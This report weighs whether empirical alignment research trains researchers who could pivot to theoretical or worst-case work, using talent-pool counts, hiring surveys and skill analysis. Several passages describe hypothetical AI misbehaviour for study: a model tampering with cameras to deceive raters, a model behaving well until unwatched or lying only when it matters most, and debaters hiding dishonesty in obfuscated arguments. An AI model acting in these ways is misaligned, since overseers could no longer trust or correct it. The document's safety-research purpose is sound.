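# Skill transfer from empirical alignment research to harder problems as a hedge

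## The claim and the conditions it depends on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. This gets harder as systems become more capable, because people can correct only the mistakes they can recognise. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that develops the Claude models, compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice will struggle to spot a grandmaster's.

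Much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Some of its defenders argue that these experiments will be useful even if alignment proves too hard to solve by experiment, because they train researchers who could then move to other kinds of work. The value of this training depends on facts about people, funding and time, most of which have little to do with AI.

### Easy and hard worlds

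Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and informed people disagree widely about it. Anthropic's statement describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large and focused scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

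A cruder division into easy and hard worlds is more useful here. In an easy world, methods that researchers improve by trial and error are enough to align very capable AI, while in a hard world they are not. Trial and error works when the errors are visible and survivable, and both conditions might fail with a sufficiently capable system. Anthropic raises the possibility that some problems will appear only once AI systems understand their own situation well enough to deceive people. If so, a method could pass every test its developers knew how to run and still fail later.

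The two divisions do not line up exactly. If alignment is unsolvable, retrained researchers could at most help to show that it is. The claim about transferable researchers therefore applies to intermediate cases, where trial and error fails but some other kind of research could still succeed. Anthropic's "near-pessimistic" scenario is close to this, and the response Anthropic sketches is to direct collective effort toward safety research while halting AI progress.

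### Three kinds of research

In empirical alignment research, people train, test or inspect existing AI models to learn how to make them behave as intended. A well-known example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI taught a language model to summarise Reddit posts. No formula defines a good summary, so the team showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then trained the summariser to produce text that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the results to the summaries that the posters themselves had written. Pushing too hard for a high score produced strange, repetitive text, so the team added a penalty for straying far from ordinary human writing. Much of the work in such a project is engineering, as well as recruiting,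 instructing and checking human raters.

Theoretical work uses mathematics and conceptual analysis, with few or no experiments, to work out what would make AI systems safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was long the best-known organization doing this work. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that developers need a theory of how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers did not foresee.

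No amount of experiment on a language model would have revealed the problem that MIRI's researchers call the Löbian obstacle, which follows from a theorem in logic. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, within some formal system T that includes arithmetic, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, so it wants a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true. For a single statement φ, the guarantee is "if T proves φ, then φ". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this conditional only for statements φ that it can already prove outright. If T proved the conditional for every φ, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So if T is consistent, the agent cannot prove the guarantee it needs to trust a successor that reasons exactly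 as it does.

Worst-case work seeks methods that hold for every plausible way a model might turn out, however unlikely. Paul Christiano, who also worked on the summarisation project, describes the procedure in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a training method, looks for any plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives its operators and resists correction, and revises the method to deal with that story. A method also fails if it is so costly that developers who used it could not compete with those who did not.

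Christiano's first example of the loop starts with a proposal to train a model that predicts what a set of cameras will record after a given action, have people rate the predicted videos, and let the AI pick plans whose videos people rate highly. He then describes how this could fail. The model understands the world better than the raters do, finds a plan that gathers influence in ways they cannot see, and uses that influence to tamper with the cameras, which then show a fiction more attractive than any real future. Christiano thinks this kind of failure is fairly likely eventually, though far from certain. He would reject the method even if the failure were unlikely, because the story contradicts nothing he knows.

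The revision gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. But the AI may have found its model of the world through a search too large for any assistant to break into explainable pieces, so people still could not find out what happened off camera. He next considers searching only among models that a person can understand. His first counterexample is an AI that represents the world purely as atoms, but this example fails because a detailed simulation of physics cannot include the computer running it. He then supposes a model that is merely more alien than human concepts, and concludes that the method probably still fails.

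The loop can end well in two ways. Researchers may find a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, and they should then build and test it. Or they may find a general account of why no algorithm can work. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that looks sound by this standard at 25–50%.

For someone thinking of moving between these kinds of work, the biggest difference is how researchers find out that they are wrong. They can answer some questions with an experiment or a proof, but they have to use judgement to decide whether a theorem's assumptions resemble a real AI system or whether a failure story is plausible. *Can we safely automate alignment research* makes this its main distinction too, separating research that people can evaluate through empirical feedback and formal methods from the rest, which it calls conceptual alignment research.

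### Useful findings or useful people

A hedge is something that is useful if the main bet fails. An airline that contracts to buy fuel at a fixed price gains little if fuel stays cheap, but saves money if the price doubles. The main bet of empirical alignment research is that alignment is easy. Calling this research a hedge means claiming that it will also leave behind something of value if alignment is hard.

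Findings from empirical work could transfer to harder problems. Anthropic relies mostly on this version of the hedge. If its safety techniques keep failing, the failures are evidence that the problem is very hard, and the company could use them to warn others. Christiano expects experiments to produce surprising results that change how theorists think. Findings can transfer without anyone changing jobs, because a theorist who has never trained a model can read the papers.

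The hedge could also work through people. Someone who believes in this version thinks that if every paper from a decade of alignment experiments vanished and only the researchers remained, a good part of the work's value in a world where alignment is hard would survive. The report discusses this version from here on.

No single author appears to have stated the claim in full, but its parts come from several sources. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 case for practising on existing models includes an argument about how the field can grow. Anthropic describes its research plans as short-term bets that it is ready to alter as it learns more, though it does not commit specifically to moving towards theory. In *My research methodology*, Christiano gives growing "capable teams and communities" as one reason for doing applied work now. But he wants those teams to build whatever the theorists come up with, which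 he expects to take far more labour than the theory did. His reason supports having experimenters available in a hard world, but not the idea that they would make good theorists.

The general principle comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord observes that people understand distant problems poorly, so early specialised work often turns out to address the wrong thing. Resources with many uses, such as money, influence and advocates for the cause, are less likely to be misdirected, so early effort should lean towards building them. Applied to alignment, the principle favours the hedge only if trained experimenters are a flexible resource. Ord warns that a movement might mistakenly accumulate specialists in one particular risk when it should be acquiring people with more general abilities. An alignment experimenter could belong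 to either group.

### Five conditions

Put together, the claim is that training people through empirical work produces useful theoretical or worst-case research if the world turns out to be hard. For that to happen, all of the following must hold:

1. A pool of researchers exists because of empirical work.
2. Their skills carry over to the new work.
3. They choose to switch, and someone pays them to.
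4. A warning arrives, and people believe it.
5. Enough time remains after the warning for the switch to matter.

The talent pool is the set of people trained through empirical alignment work who might later do other work. A headcount overstates its value as a hedge, because only people the field would not otherwise have had add to it. A mathematician who would have gone into theory, but chose experiments because that is where the jobs were, adds nothing. She may even weaken the hedge, since the field has lost the years of theory she would have done.

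A pivot is a researcher's move to a problem or method distant from their earlier work. Their retained productivity is their output after the pivot as a fraction of what a specialist in the new area would produce. Large studies of scientists and inventors report a pivot penalty, a fall in a work's impact as its distance from the author's earlier work grows, and this is a reason not to assume that the fraction is close to one. The fraction will also depend on the new area. Someone who has trained models for years can probably judge whether a story about how training goes wrong is realistic, but may have little to offer on the Löbian obstacle. It is hardest to tell whether research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, would transfer. Taste could be the most valuable thing empirical researchers bring if it is general, but it won't transfer if it is really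 a feel for which experiments will work.

The hedge also depends on empirical researchers being willing to switch to harder problems. Critics of the empirical programme accuse it of streetlighting, which means working on problems because they are tractable rather than because they matter most. John Wentworth, a theoretical researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field selects for people who work on easy problems, and that a habit of flinching away from hard ones compounds the effect. If he is right, the pool consists disproportionately of the people least inclined to switch. Those who did switch would also need salaries and places to work. A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* describes theoretical alignment as being in a slump, because it is hard to see how it connects to large language models. A newcomer has a harder time in a field with few mentors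 and few agreed problems than in a thriving one.

A warning here means evidence strong enough to convince researchers and funders that they are in a hard world. Plenty of people already believe this because of arguments and do not need a warning, and many of them already do theory. The hedge depends on persuading everyone else, but Anthropic, which advocates the empirical programme, says that signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot. It also says that such a scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

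After the warning, researchers need retraining time, the interval between deciding to pivot and doing useful work in the new area. The research itself then takes years, and extra people may not shorten it much. Ord calls this serial depth. Builders, for example, cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. He was least sure of this consideration and could not say how many years' head start it requires. Ord also argues, in *Broad Timelines*, that the evidence does not establish when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their portfolio of work around that uncertainty.

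### Why one weak link limits the whole

These conditions multiply. Let N be the size of the pool, s the share who switch, r their retained productivity, T the years between the warning and the moment when a solution has to be ready, and R the retraining time in years. The pool then yields

N × s × r × (T − R)

years of specialist-equivalent work, and nothing if no warning comes or if T is no longer than R. With invented numbers, take 1,000 researchers of whom a tenth switch, at half a specialist's productivity, with five years to go and two spent retraining. That makes 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 150 specialist-years, the same as 30 specialists at work for the full five years. If one in a hundred switches instead of one in ten, the total drops to 15. If the warning comes two years before the deadline, it is zero.

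A larger pool can make up for low willingness to switch or low productivity. If the pool is ten times as large and the switching rate is a tenth as high, the same number of people switch, so advocates of the hedge can concede a good deal about skills and still have a case. But the hedge fails if the warning comes too late or nobody believes it, regardless of the pool's size, willingness or productivity.

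The same holds for probabilities. Suppose four of the conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, and the remaining one has a 10% chance. The probability that all five hold is then about 7%, and making the other four certain would raise it only to 10%. Even if all five hold, the result is only effort on the harder problems, which may not succeed. In *My research methodology*, Christiano thought it about as likely as not that no big theoretical insights were coming.

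The links also affect one another. A frightening enough warning would make people less attached to their current projects and free up money, so belief and willingness should rise together. But a stronger warning may also leave less time. The evidence that would convince the most sceptical funder will probably come from very capable systems, and once those systems exist, there may be few years left to use it.

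## How empirical research builds a pool of researchers

The size of the talent pool depends on how many people can do empirical alignment work and how quickly a newcomer can learn it. Ajeya Cotra gave optimistic answers to both questions in 2021. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, but was giving her own opinion. She mainly argued that the research would be worth doing for its results, and added that its capacity to grow was perhaps its most important advantage over other kinds of alignment research.

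### Practising on models that know more than their users

Cotra's leading example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. It often didn't, because it had learned to continue text, and a stranger's guess is one natural continuation of a health question. Cotra called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they have the potential to outperform a particular group of people at a particular task. She wanted researchers to find ways to realize that potential on tasks such as giving advice or writing stories, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

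Projects like this resemble the long-run problem, in which people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves at nearly everything. Cotra argued for them on the grounds that researchers should "practice the thing we eventually want to be good at".

She called her most concrete proposal sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. In translation between English and French, for example, researchers first train a model with feedback from people fluent in both languages to set the standard. They then look for a procedure that lets people who barely know one of the languages train an equally good translator. They might break the task into small pieces, train a model to explain unfamiliar terms, or have the translator justify its choices in words the raters understand. They can then compare the two translators to see whether the weaker supervision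 worked.

No such comparison will be possible once a model is better than every expert. Cotra guessed that procedures that had worked in several domains, and with raters of different abilities, would keep working past that point. She also said she was very unsure how much the work would help with an AI that behaves well only until it is free to misbehave, though she expected milder versions of that behaviour to appear first, where researchers could study them. In a hard world these guesses turn out wrong, and the case for having done the experiments depends much more on the researchers they trained.

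### What a newcomer does and learns

According to Cotra, most of the daily work is software and machine-learning engineering, dealing with human contractors, and common-sense problem-solving. One lead researcher can set the goals for many people, who work on tasks that give fairly quick feedback. She guessed that a strong generalist with a software background could retrain in machine-learning engineering in 6 to 12 months and start contributing, if an organisation was ready to take them on. That is only the time needed to become useful under a lead, and becoming a lead presumably takes much longer.

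Newcomers learn whom to choose as raters, how long to train them, how to word questions, how to combine conflicting judgements, and how to catch careless answers. Teams also build software that makes the next project cheaper. Cotra expected most of this to develop eventually without special effort, but she wanted it sooner and better, especially if powerful AI was close.

Funders and reviewers can also tell more easily whether an experimental paper is progress than whether a conceptual essay is. Cotra thought this would give the field more of a shared direction and junior researchers stronger mentors. She also thought impressive demonstrations would win over machine-learning researchers with no prior interest in alignment and help the careers of those already interested.

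Cotra suggested that, for most people, the value of joining a research area first rises and then falls as the area fills up. An almost empty field has nobody to mentor beginners, nobody for experienced researchers to hire, and no audience for results. She believed that the value of joining empirical alignment was still rising, so each person who joined would make it easier for the next. She also did not expect useful projects to run out soon, because each more capable model brings new tasks to align it to. The work might absorb a constant share of all machine-learning activity, perhaps 1% or 5%. In 2021 the obstacle was that only a few organisations offered such jobs.

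Cotra cared who filled these research positions. An engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed gets some of the same technical experience, but is much less likely to spend a career on the long-run problem. This matters even more for the hedge than for the research itself. A finding about human feedback is equally true whoever made it, but the hedge depends on researchers later moving to harder and more obscure problems, and someone who was never worried about AI has little reason to leave a good job to do that.

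### Why the pool can grow large

Cotra contrasted empirical work with conceptual research, her term for pen-and-paper work such as MIRI's and Christiano's. She wrote that its questions are often unclear, and that people rarely get far with them unless they have a certain inspiration or a "taste" that is hard to pin down. She therefore expected that more people could eventually contribute to empirical work.

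Empirical research can recruit widely because most recruits don't need the taste in choosing problems that theoretical research is said to require. A programmer can be useful in her first year without ever choosing a problem. The pool's size is therefore weak evidence of how many people in it could do theory, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as a hedge. If taste is a rare gift, a thousand engineers hired for their engineering will include about as many potential theorists as a thousand equally able people from anywhere else.

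The outlook is better if people learn research taste by practising it, but the practice has to include choosing problems. In Cotra's picture, many people work under one lead, and the leads do most of the choosing. If each lead directs nine others, a pool of 1,000 contains 100 people who regularly decide what is worth working on, and the hedge depends mainly on them.

Christiano led the project on summarising Reddit posts and, by Cotra's account, still thought it important. He rated such research among the best kinds of alignment work that can take in many people, though he considered conceptual work a better use of his own time. Both views make sense if few people can do the conceptual work he does, but then most researchers in the pool could not follow him into it.

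Cotra imagined people moving mainly from theory to empirical work. She regarded empirical work as a strong baseline, and thought that anyone who believed they had a special insight should pursue it for at least a couple of years and return to the baseline if it went badly. The hedge needs disappointed experimenters to move into theory, which she considered harder to enter and harder to judge.

### The replies from MIRI

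Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then researchers at MIRI, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky was much more positive than she had expected, and said that if a proposal as good as the summarisation project were struggling to get funding, he would write to other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it. Their objections were mostly about how people would end up spending their time.

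Hubinger wanted research on getting models to tell people everything they know, and he doubted that asking teams to build something useful would lead there. A team that wanted GPT-3 to give good medical advice would have to do a great deal of work specific to medicine, which would teach it little about alignment. Researchers who attacked the general problem directly could try many techniques quickly, while a team that had to deliver something useful could not. He compared this to research on the board game Go, where people learn a lot about AI from using general methods but very little from using tricks specific to Go. If he is right, two people can spend the same five years in empirical alignment and learn very different things, depending on whether they work on general problems or specific applications.

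Cotra replied that usefulness was only a check on whether a team had picked a hard enough problem. She said teams should stop well short of making a product, as the summarisation team did when it decided not to collect examples from expert writers. Hubinger agreed that the summarisation project was the kind of research he had in mind, which removed much of the disagreement, but he still expected her framing to produce "a lot of useless product engineering".

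Cotra also said that most people didn't understand Christiano's ideas well enough to know whether they were testing them. She wanted Christiano to continue, but she saw limited room for that kind of thinking and few people who could do it well. She saw much more room for experiments. Hubinger agreed that Christiano's work was hard to replicate. Both accepted that theoretical ability was scarce, and Cotra took this as a reason to build up a different kind of work. Neither proposed the new recruits as a future supply of theorists.

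Yudkowsky also cared about which tasks would teach people something. He argued that a task with a clear automatic score and no need for human judgement doesn't force researchers to confront any interesting part of the problem, because they already know how to train networks. Human judgement is expensive, so a team that depends on it may have to find a more efficient way to use it. He also wanted funders to describe the problem precisely and leave the method open, since in his experience about 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. Cotra revised her text to make it less prescriptive. Leaving the method open would also give more people practice at choosing an approach, although neither of them made that argument.

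### How many people there are, and how few do theory

The field has grown since then. The most detailed breakdown by research area is a 2025 tally of 70 organisations that do or did technical AI safety research. Its compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then intuitively estimated the full-time equivalents at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The total was about 600, up from about 300 in the same person's estimate for 2022. A curve fitted to the whole series since 2010 grows by 21% a year.

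Adding up the entries for organisations still active in 2025 gives the following picture.

| Research area | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 170–200 |
| Interpretability (studying the inside of models) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
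| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Everything else | 37 |

The top row gives a range because the compiler entered one organisation twice, with different numbers. The 12 theorists make up about 2% of the total and work at four small groups, the largest with five people. MIRI is missing because the tally lists its technical research as closed in 2024. However, in the discussion of *PSA* in June 2026, a commenter quoted MIRI's Rob Bensinger as saying that it still had a very small alignment team. A broader definition might add LawZero, which is trying to design an AI that models the world without acting in it, and Timaeus, which applies pure mathematics to trained networks. Including those two and a couple of one-person efforts brings the number of theorists to 32, or about 5%.

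All of these figures are rough. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that his group had about 18 technical staff working on safety, while the tally listed 10. Another reader noticed that the compiler's revisions consistently raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true current total might be one and a half to two times the tally's. Academics are the easiest to miss because many don't belong to a self-described safety organisation, and some of these academics do theory. But theorists would make up a fifth of the true total only if the tally undercounted them more than ten times as badly as everyone else.

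Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a much larger figure of more than 500 full-time equivalents working "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its output. Most of these people work on the teams at AI companies that turn a raw language model into a product. The 2025 tally counts only 15 safety researchers at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, so it evidently leaves most of them out. How many of them belong in the talent pool is debatable. They know how to shape a model's behaviour, but companies would employ many of them even if nobody worried about catastrophe, and a large number may resemble Cotra's news-feed engineer. Safety teams proper make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies that Arb Research compared.

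According to the review's *Methodology* page, its compilers gathered more than 3,000 links, used language models for a first sorting, checked the results by hand and asked 50 safety researchers to look over the parts they knew. They spent only about two hours on each entry and relied on public work, so they could easily have missed people who think for years before publishing, as theorists sometimes do. They estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which is close to the tally's figure. At that rate the pool doubles in just under four years.

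*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists five research agendas under the heading of theory. In one, agent foundations, researchers try to define notions such as agency and optimisation exactly. In another, they look for proofs that a safety procedure will succeed given enough data and training, and in a third, they try to formalise explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. The review lists other heavily mathematical agendas under different headings. So the few theorists are also divided among several quite different programmes, and an experimenter who wanted to join one might find only two or three people in the world to learn from.

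Worst-case work overlaps more with the existing pool. AI control researchers assume that a model is misaligned and trying to get around its safeguards, and they look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Arb Research classes this as engineering aimed at the worst case, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the places doing it. The table's figure of 11 counts only organisations devoted to control, so the true number is higher. These researchers already practise imagining how a model might defeat a safeguard, but they do it with experiments, so moving to Christiano's kind of research would change their method more than their outlook.

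The available figures for 2026 are looser. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, listed the groups they knew to be working directly on how to align a superintelligent AI: the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they had no strong view on where to draw the line. A reply that another commenter credits to Christiano puts the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred, including those researching how to supervise and understand current models. The writer expects much of that research to remain useful as systems become more capable. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions. Under either definition, people looking for methods that would work at any level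 of capability are a small minority.

That minority may soon grow. Sequent plans to pursue a portfolio of approaches with a strong theoretical element, and Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that it wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and hopes to raise $100–150 million at first. Even 40 would be more than three times the 12 theorists in the table, though not all of Sequent's staff would do theory. Daniel Murfet, one of the people behind Sequent, gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Empirical alignment work played no part in his training as a mathematician.

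### What employers select for

Far more people now want to enter the field than it can employ. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about four times the field's technical headcount in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Cotra worried in 2021 that too few organisations were offering jobs. There are many more such organisations now, but they struggle to take on junior staff.

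In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs one of the largest fellowships. Most of them worked on the technical side of AI safety. His report summarises their impressions and gives no statistics. The main constraint they described was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality drops, and more money doesn't change that. Organisations therefore hire people who need very little supervision and turn away promising candidates who would need more.

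Cotra expected clearer results to bring stronger mentorship. They may have done so for the people who got in, but the number of mentors has not kept up with the number of beginners. This shortage limits how fast the pool can grow, however many people apply, because someone has to train this year's juniors to supervise next year's.

The MATS Research report sorts researchers into types. Iterators run experiments quickly and develop an existing agenda, while Connectors create new lines of research. Employers currently strongly prefer Iterators. In the discussion under the report, a respondent from MATS explained that most organisations begin with one Connector, whose agenda everyone else iterates on. This resembles Cotra's picture of many people working under one lead.

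A hard world is one where the existing experimental agendas have failed, so it would need Connectors most. The report suggests that training people to set agendas may help the field more than training more people to follow them. Most of the technical organisations interviewed expect Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments and raises the standard expected of junior staff. This is a forecast by employers who are still hiring Iterators, and MATS has not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report held up.

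Employers also want more training in machine learning, and people who can navigate a large existing codebase, coordinate with other teams, and judge how much care a piece of code needs based on how long it has to last. At the leading AI companies, the people who build safety measures into products mostly come from the existing engineering staff, because outsiders can't learn those systems. The report describes research taste, which it says includes scoping projects and setting priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill. Employers in empirical research therefore value the quality that Cotra associated with conceptual research, though they may mean something different by the term.

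Some people told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. The hedge depends on this difference, because someone who switched to theory would have few colleagues and little supervision. Interviews and publications help less in judging independence than having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. MATS proposes that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence.

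This hiring process makes the employed part of the pool smaller than the number of applicants suggests, but probably better. Employers who can't supervise anyone closely have a strong reason to choose people who can work alone, which is more than Cotra's account of entry required. But the references that decide who gets hired come mostly from established researchers in the existing field, who have watched the candidate do the same kind of research they do. A mentor may know that a fellow chooses good experiments but not whether she could tell a promising theorem from a useless one.

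## Which skills carry over to theoretical and worst-case work

Some of an empirical researcher's abilities would carry over to theoretical work better than others. Someone who has spent five years on alignment experiments can write and debug training code, design a fair test, and roughly predict how a model will react to a change in its training. She may be no better than when she started at proving theorems, finding the flaw in her own favourite idea, or turning a vague worry into a solvable problem. Theory groups' published descriptions of the people they want show how much they value each of these abilities.

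### What theory groups ask for

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. For example, the usual way to estimate a small network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC looks for algorithms that estimate the average from the network's internal structure instead. According to its current hiring page, most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with empirical machine learning is a plus but not a requirement.

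In 2025, ARC had two hiring streams, one for people with a strong theoretical background and one for people with some theory and some experimental experience. ARC's current hiring page no longer mentions the second stream, though this may mean little, since ARC was still working out how to interview those candidates. Both streams required some theory, and applicants to the first had to take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. Years of training language models would do little to prepare someone for that test.

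ARC asks less of the fellows it supervises through the MATS programme. The requirements in MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* include mathematical maturity and the background of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university in mathematics, physics or computer science. ARC prefers people who can do productive research without a formal statement of the problem. Basic machine-learning engineering is optional.

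Across its theory track, MATS wants independent people who are good at formal reasoning and can explain abstract ideas clearly in writing. Strong applicants have included mathematicians, theoretical physicists and computer scientists, economic theorists, and philosophers who work with formal methods. Machine learning is not on that list, but MATS cares less about what applicants studied than about written evidence that they can do hard formal work.

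Abram Demski, one of the track's mentors, studies when one reasoner with limited computing power should come to trust another, a question close to the one behind the Löbian obstacle. He says a candidate's fit is roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, and doesn't include experience with language models. A fellow with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, and one with no philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

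PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, has a higher entry standard. For its 2026 residency, it sought doctoral or postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science or a related subject, or people with equivalent research experience.

Experimenters have a better chance where theory and experiment mix. One MATS theory stream, on how networks represent the world, suits people strong in either mathematical modelling or machine-learning engineering. Work in another often pairs a theorem with an experiment. In 2026, Timaeus advertised for an "experimentalist" who knew enough theory to follow its research, but did not ask for in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory, the branch of mathematics behind that research. A good experimenter could probably take a job like this without years of retraining.

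The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the largest effort to recruit theorists. It takes a proposal for aligning AI, lists the claims a developer would have to defend, and looks for gaps in the argument. It then tries to state those gaps as well-defined problems in existing fields and to fund experts who don't yet work on alignment. In 2025 its alignment team thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field had. People can work on most of these problems separately, without knowing the whole argument. The team invited complexity theorists and game theorists to get in touch, as well as machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists, and people who could build datasets or run experiments on humans.

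UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups topics by discipline so that specialists can go straight to the questions in their own field. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first funding round drew more than 800 applications. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study rules and incentives, and a Stanford team led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, which uses ideas from physics to make the results of training more predictable. Applications are now closed, and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

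In their job advertisements for theory roles, these organisations mostly look for people who already know the relevant mathematics. That is a poor sign for the hedge, but employers can be wrong about who would succeed. ARC had four permanent staff in 2025, so it has hired too few people to know how a typical experimenter would do.

### Engineering, experiments and knowledge of models

Engineering skill transfers easily, but theory groups don't need much of it. Most of the projects ARC offers its fellows are primarily theoretical, and only a few involve implementing an algorithm to see how well it performs. ARC is collecting expressions of interest from engineers who would use AI to automate some of its research, though it doesn't know when or whether it will hire any. The applied teams Christiano wanted would be of little use until theorists had found a method worth building.

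Experimental design is more useful, because theorists need to know whether their assumptions hold for real models. Checking this is harder than ordinary testing, since the aim is to learn about systems that don't exist yet. In sandwiching, for example, researchers use tasks that experts can check. UK AISI warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on those tasks, so researchers would miss the failures that matter.

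In another kind of test, a red team tries to make an alignment method fail. It trains a model to pursue bad goals, using any data and techniques within a limit on computing power. The researchers then apply their method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. This is good practice for worst-case work because the people running the test have to think about what an adversary would do.

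Experimenters also know a lot about how models behave. A theorist who has never trained a network might spend months on a failure that no realistic training process would produce, and that an experienced colleague could rule out in an afternoon. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly, because each generation of models behaves differently. It can also mislead in worst-case work, where a failure story counts if it is plausible, even if it is unlikely. Someone who has watched hundreds of training runs may reject a story because she has never seen it happen, even though it concerns systems far more capable than any she has trained.

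### Mathematics and the physics-postdoc threshold

Empirical alignment work teaches people some statistics and whatever mathematics they need to understand their models, but it rarely gives them practice at proving new theorems. Experimenters who are good at this mostly learned it before they started empirical work. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, used to work on human feedback and interpretability at OpenAI, but he already had a doctorate in set theory. Many experimenters may be like him. If so, empirical work brought them into alignment and taught them about models, but their mathematical skill came from earlier training.

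Wentworth thinks the necessary ability is rare. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he says that making any progress on the core problems takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc". He means the skill, not the credential, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see ways to start where others see none. He doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning gives people comparable general skill. He has tried training people who lack the background, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

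If this is right, most of the pool could not do the harder work, and a crash course after a warning would not help them. Wentworth's evidence is his own experience, though. He mentions the physicists he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, but physicists who looked at the problem and saw no way to contribute presumably did not attend. One reviewer of his essay says he is wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in the MATS programme. A more sympathetic reviewer found much of the essay insightful but thought that people with well-developed curiosity and research taste could do great alignment work without aiming directly at the central problem.

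The hiring evidence partly supports Wentworth. PIBBSS wants people at about the level he describes, while ARC accepts fellows with the knowledge of a strong undergraduate. Those fellows have a mentor who helps choose the project, so they don't have to find their own way into the problem. The bar for useful work is probably lower than Wentworth thinks when someone else has found a way to start. That would make the few people who can find one more valuable, because each could give work to several others.

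### Finding the flaw in one's own proposal

In theoretical and worst-case work, researchers often have to find the flaws in their ideas by thinking. For example, ARC's fellowship projects include looking for counterexamples to proposed algorithms, as Christiano does with his own proposals.

According to UK AISI, building experiments helped reveal a flaw in debate, a proposed method for supervising very capable AI. In debate, researchers train systems to argue about a question in front of a judge, hoping that honesty will be the winning strategy because an opponent can expose a lie. The flaw, which UK AISI's members call the obfuscated arguments problem, is that a dishonest debater can produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to find the mistake than the argument took to write. If each extra step doubled the time needed to check the argument, twenty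 extra steps would multiply it by about a million. UK AISI's team has been working on a new form of debate meant to avoid the problem. This work needs complexity theory, which studies how the difficulty of a computation grows with its size.

Experimental training can also leave people with the wrong instincts about rare errors. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch imagines a million uses of AI, any one of which could cause a catastrophe. He calculates that people would have to be about 99.99994% sure of each use to be even 55% sure that all of them will go well. If a team runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the usual statistical standard, which would mean 3,000 failures over a million uses, though a good experimenter would know this and ask for more tests.

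More tests help only if failures are random. UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model might control when it fails. It could answer honestly in every test and lie only once, when lying would do the most damage, so even a failure rate of one in a million would not be reassuring. Security and AI control researchers already think about failures this way, but someone who has spent years reporting average benchmark scores would have to learn to.

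### Framing problems and research taste

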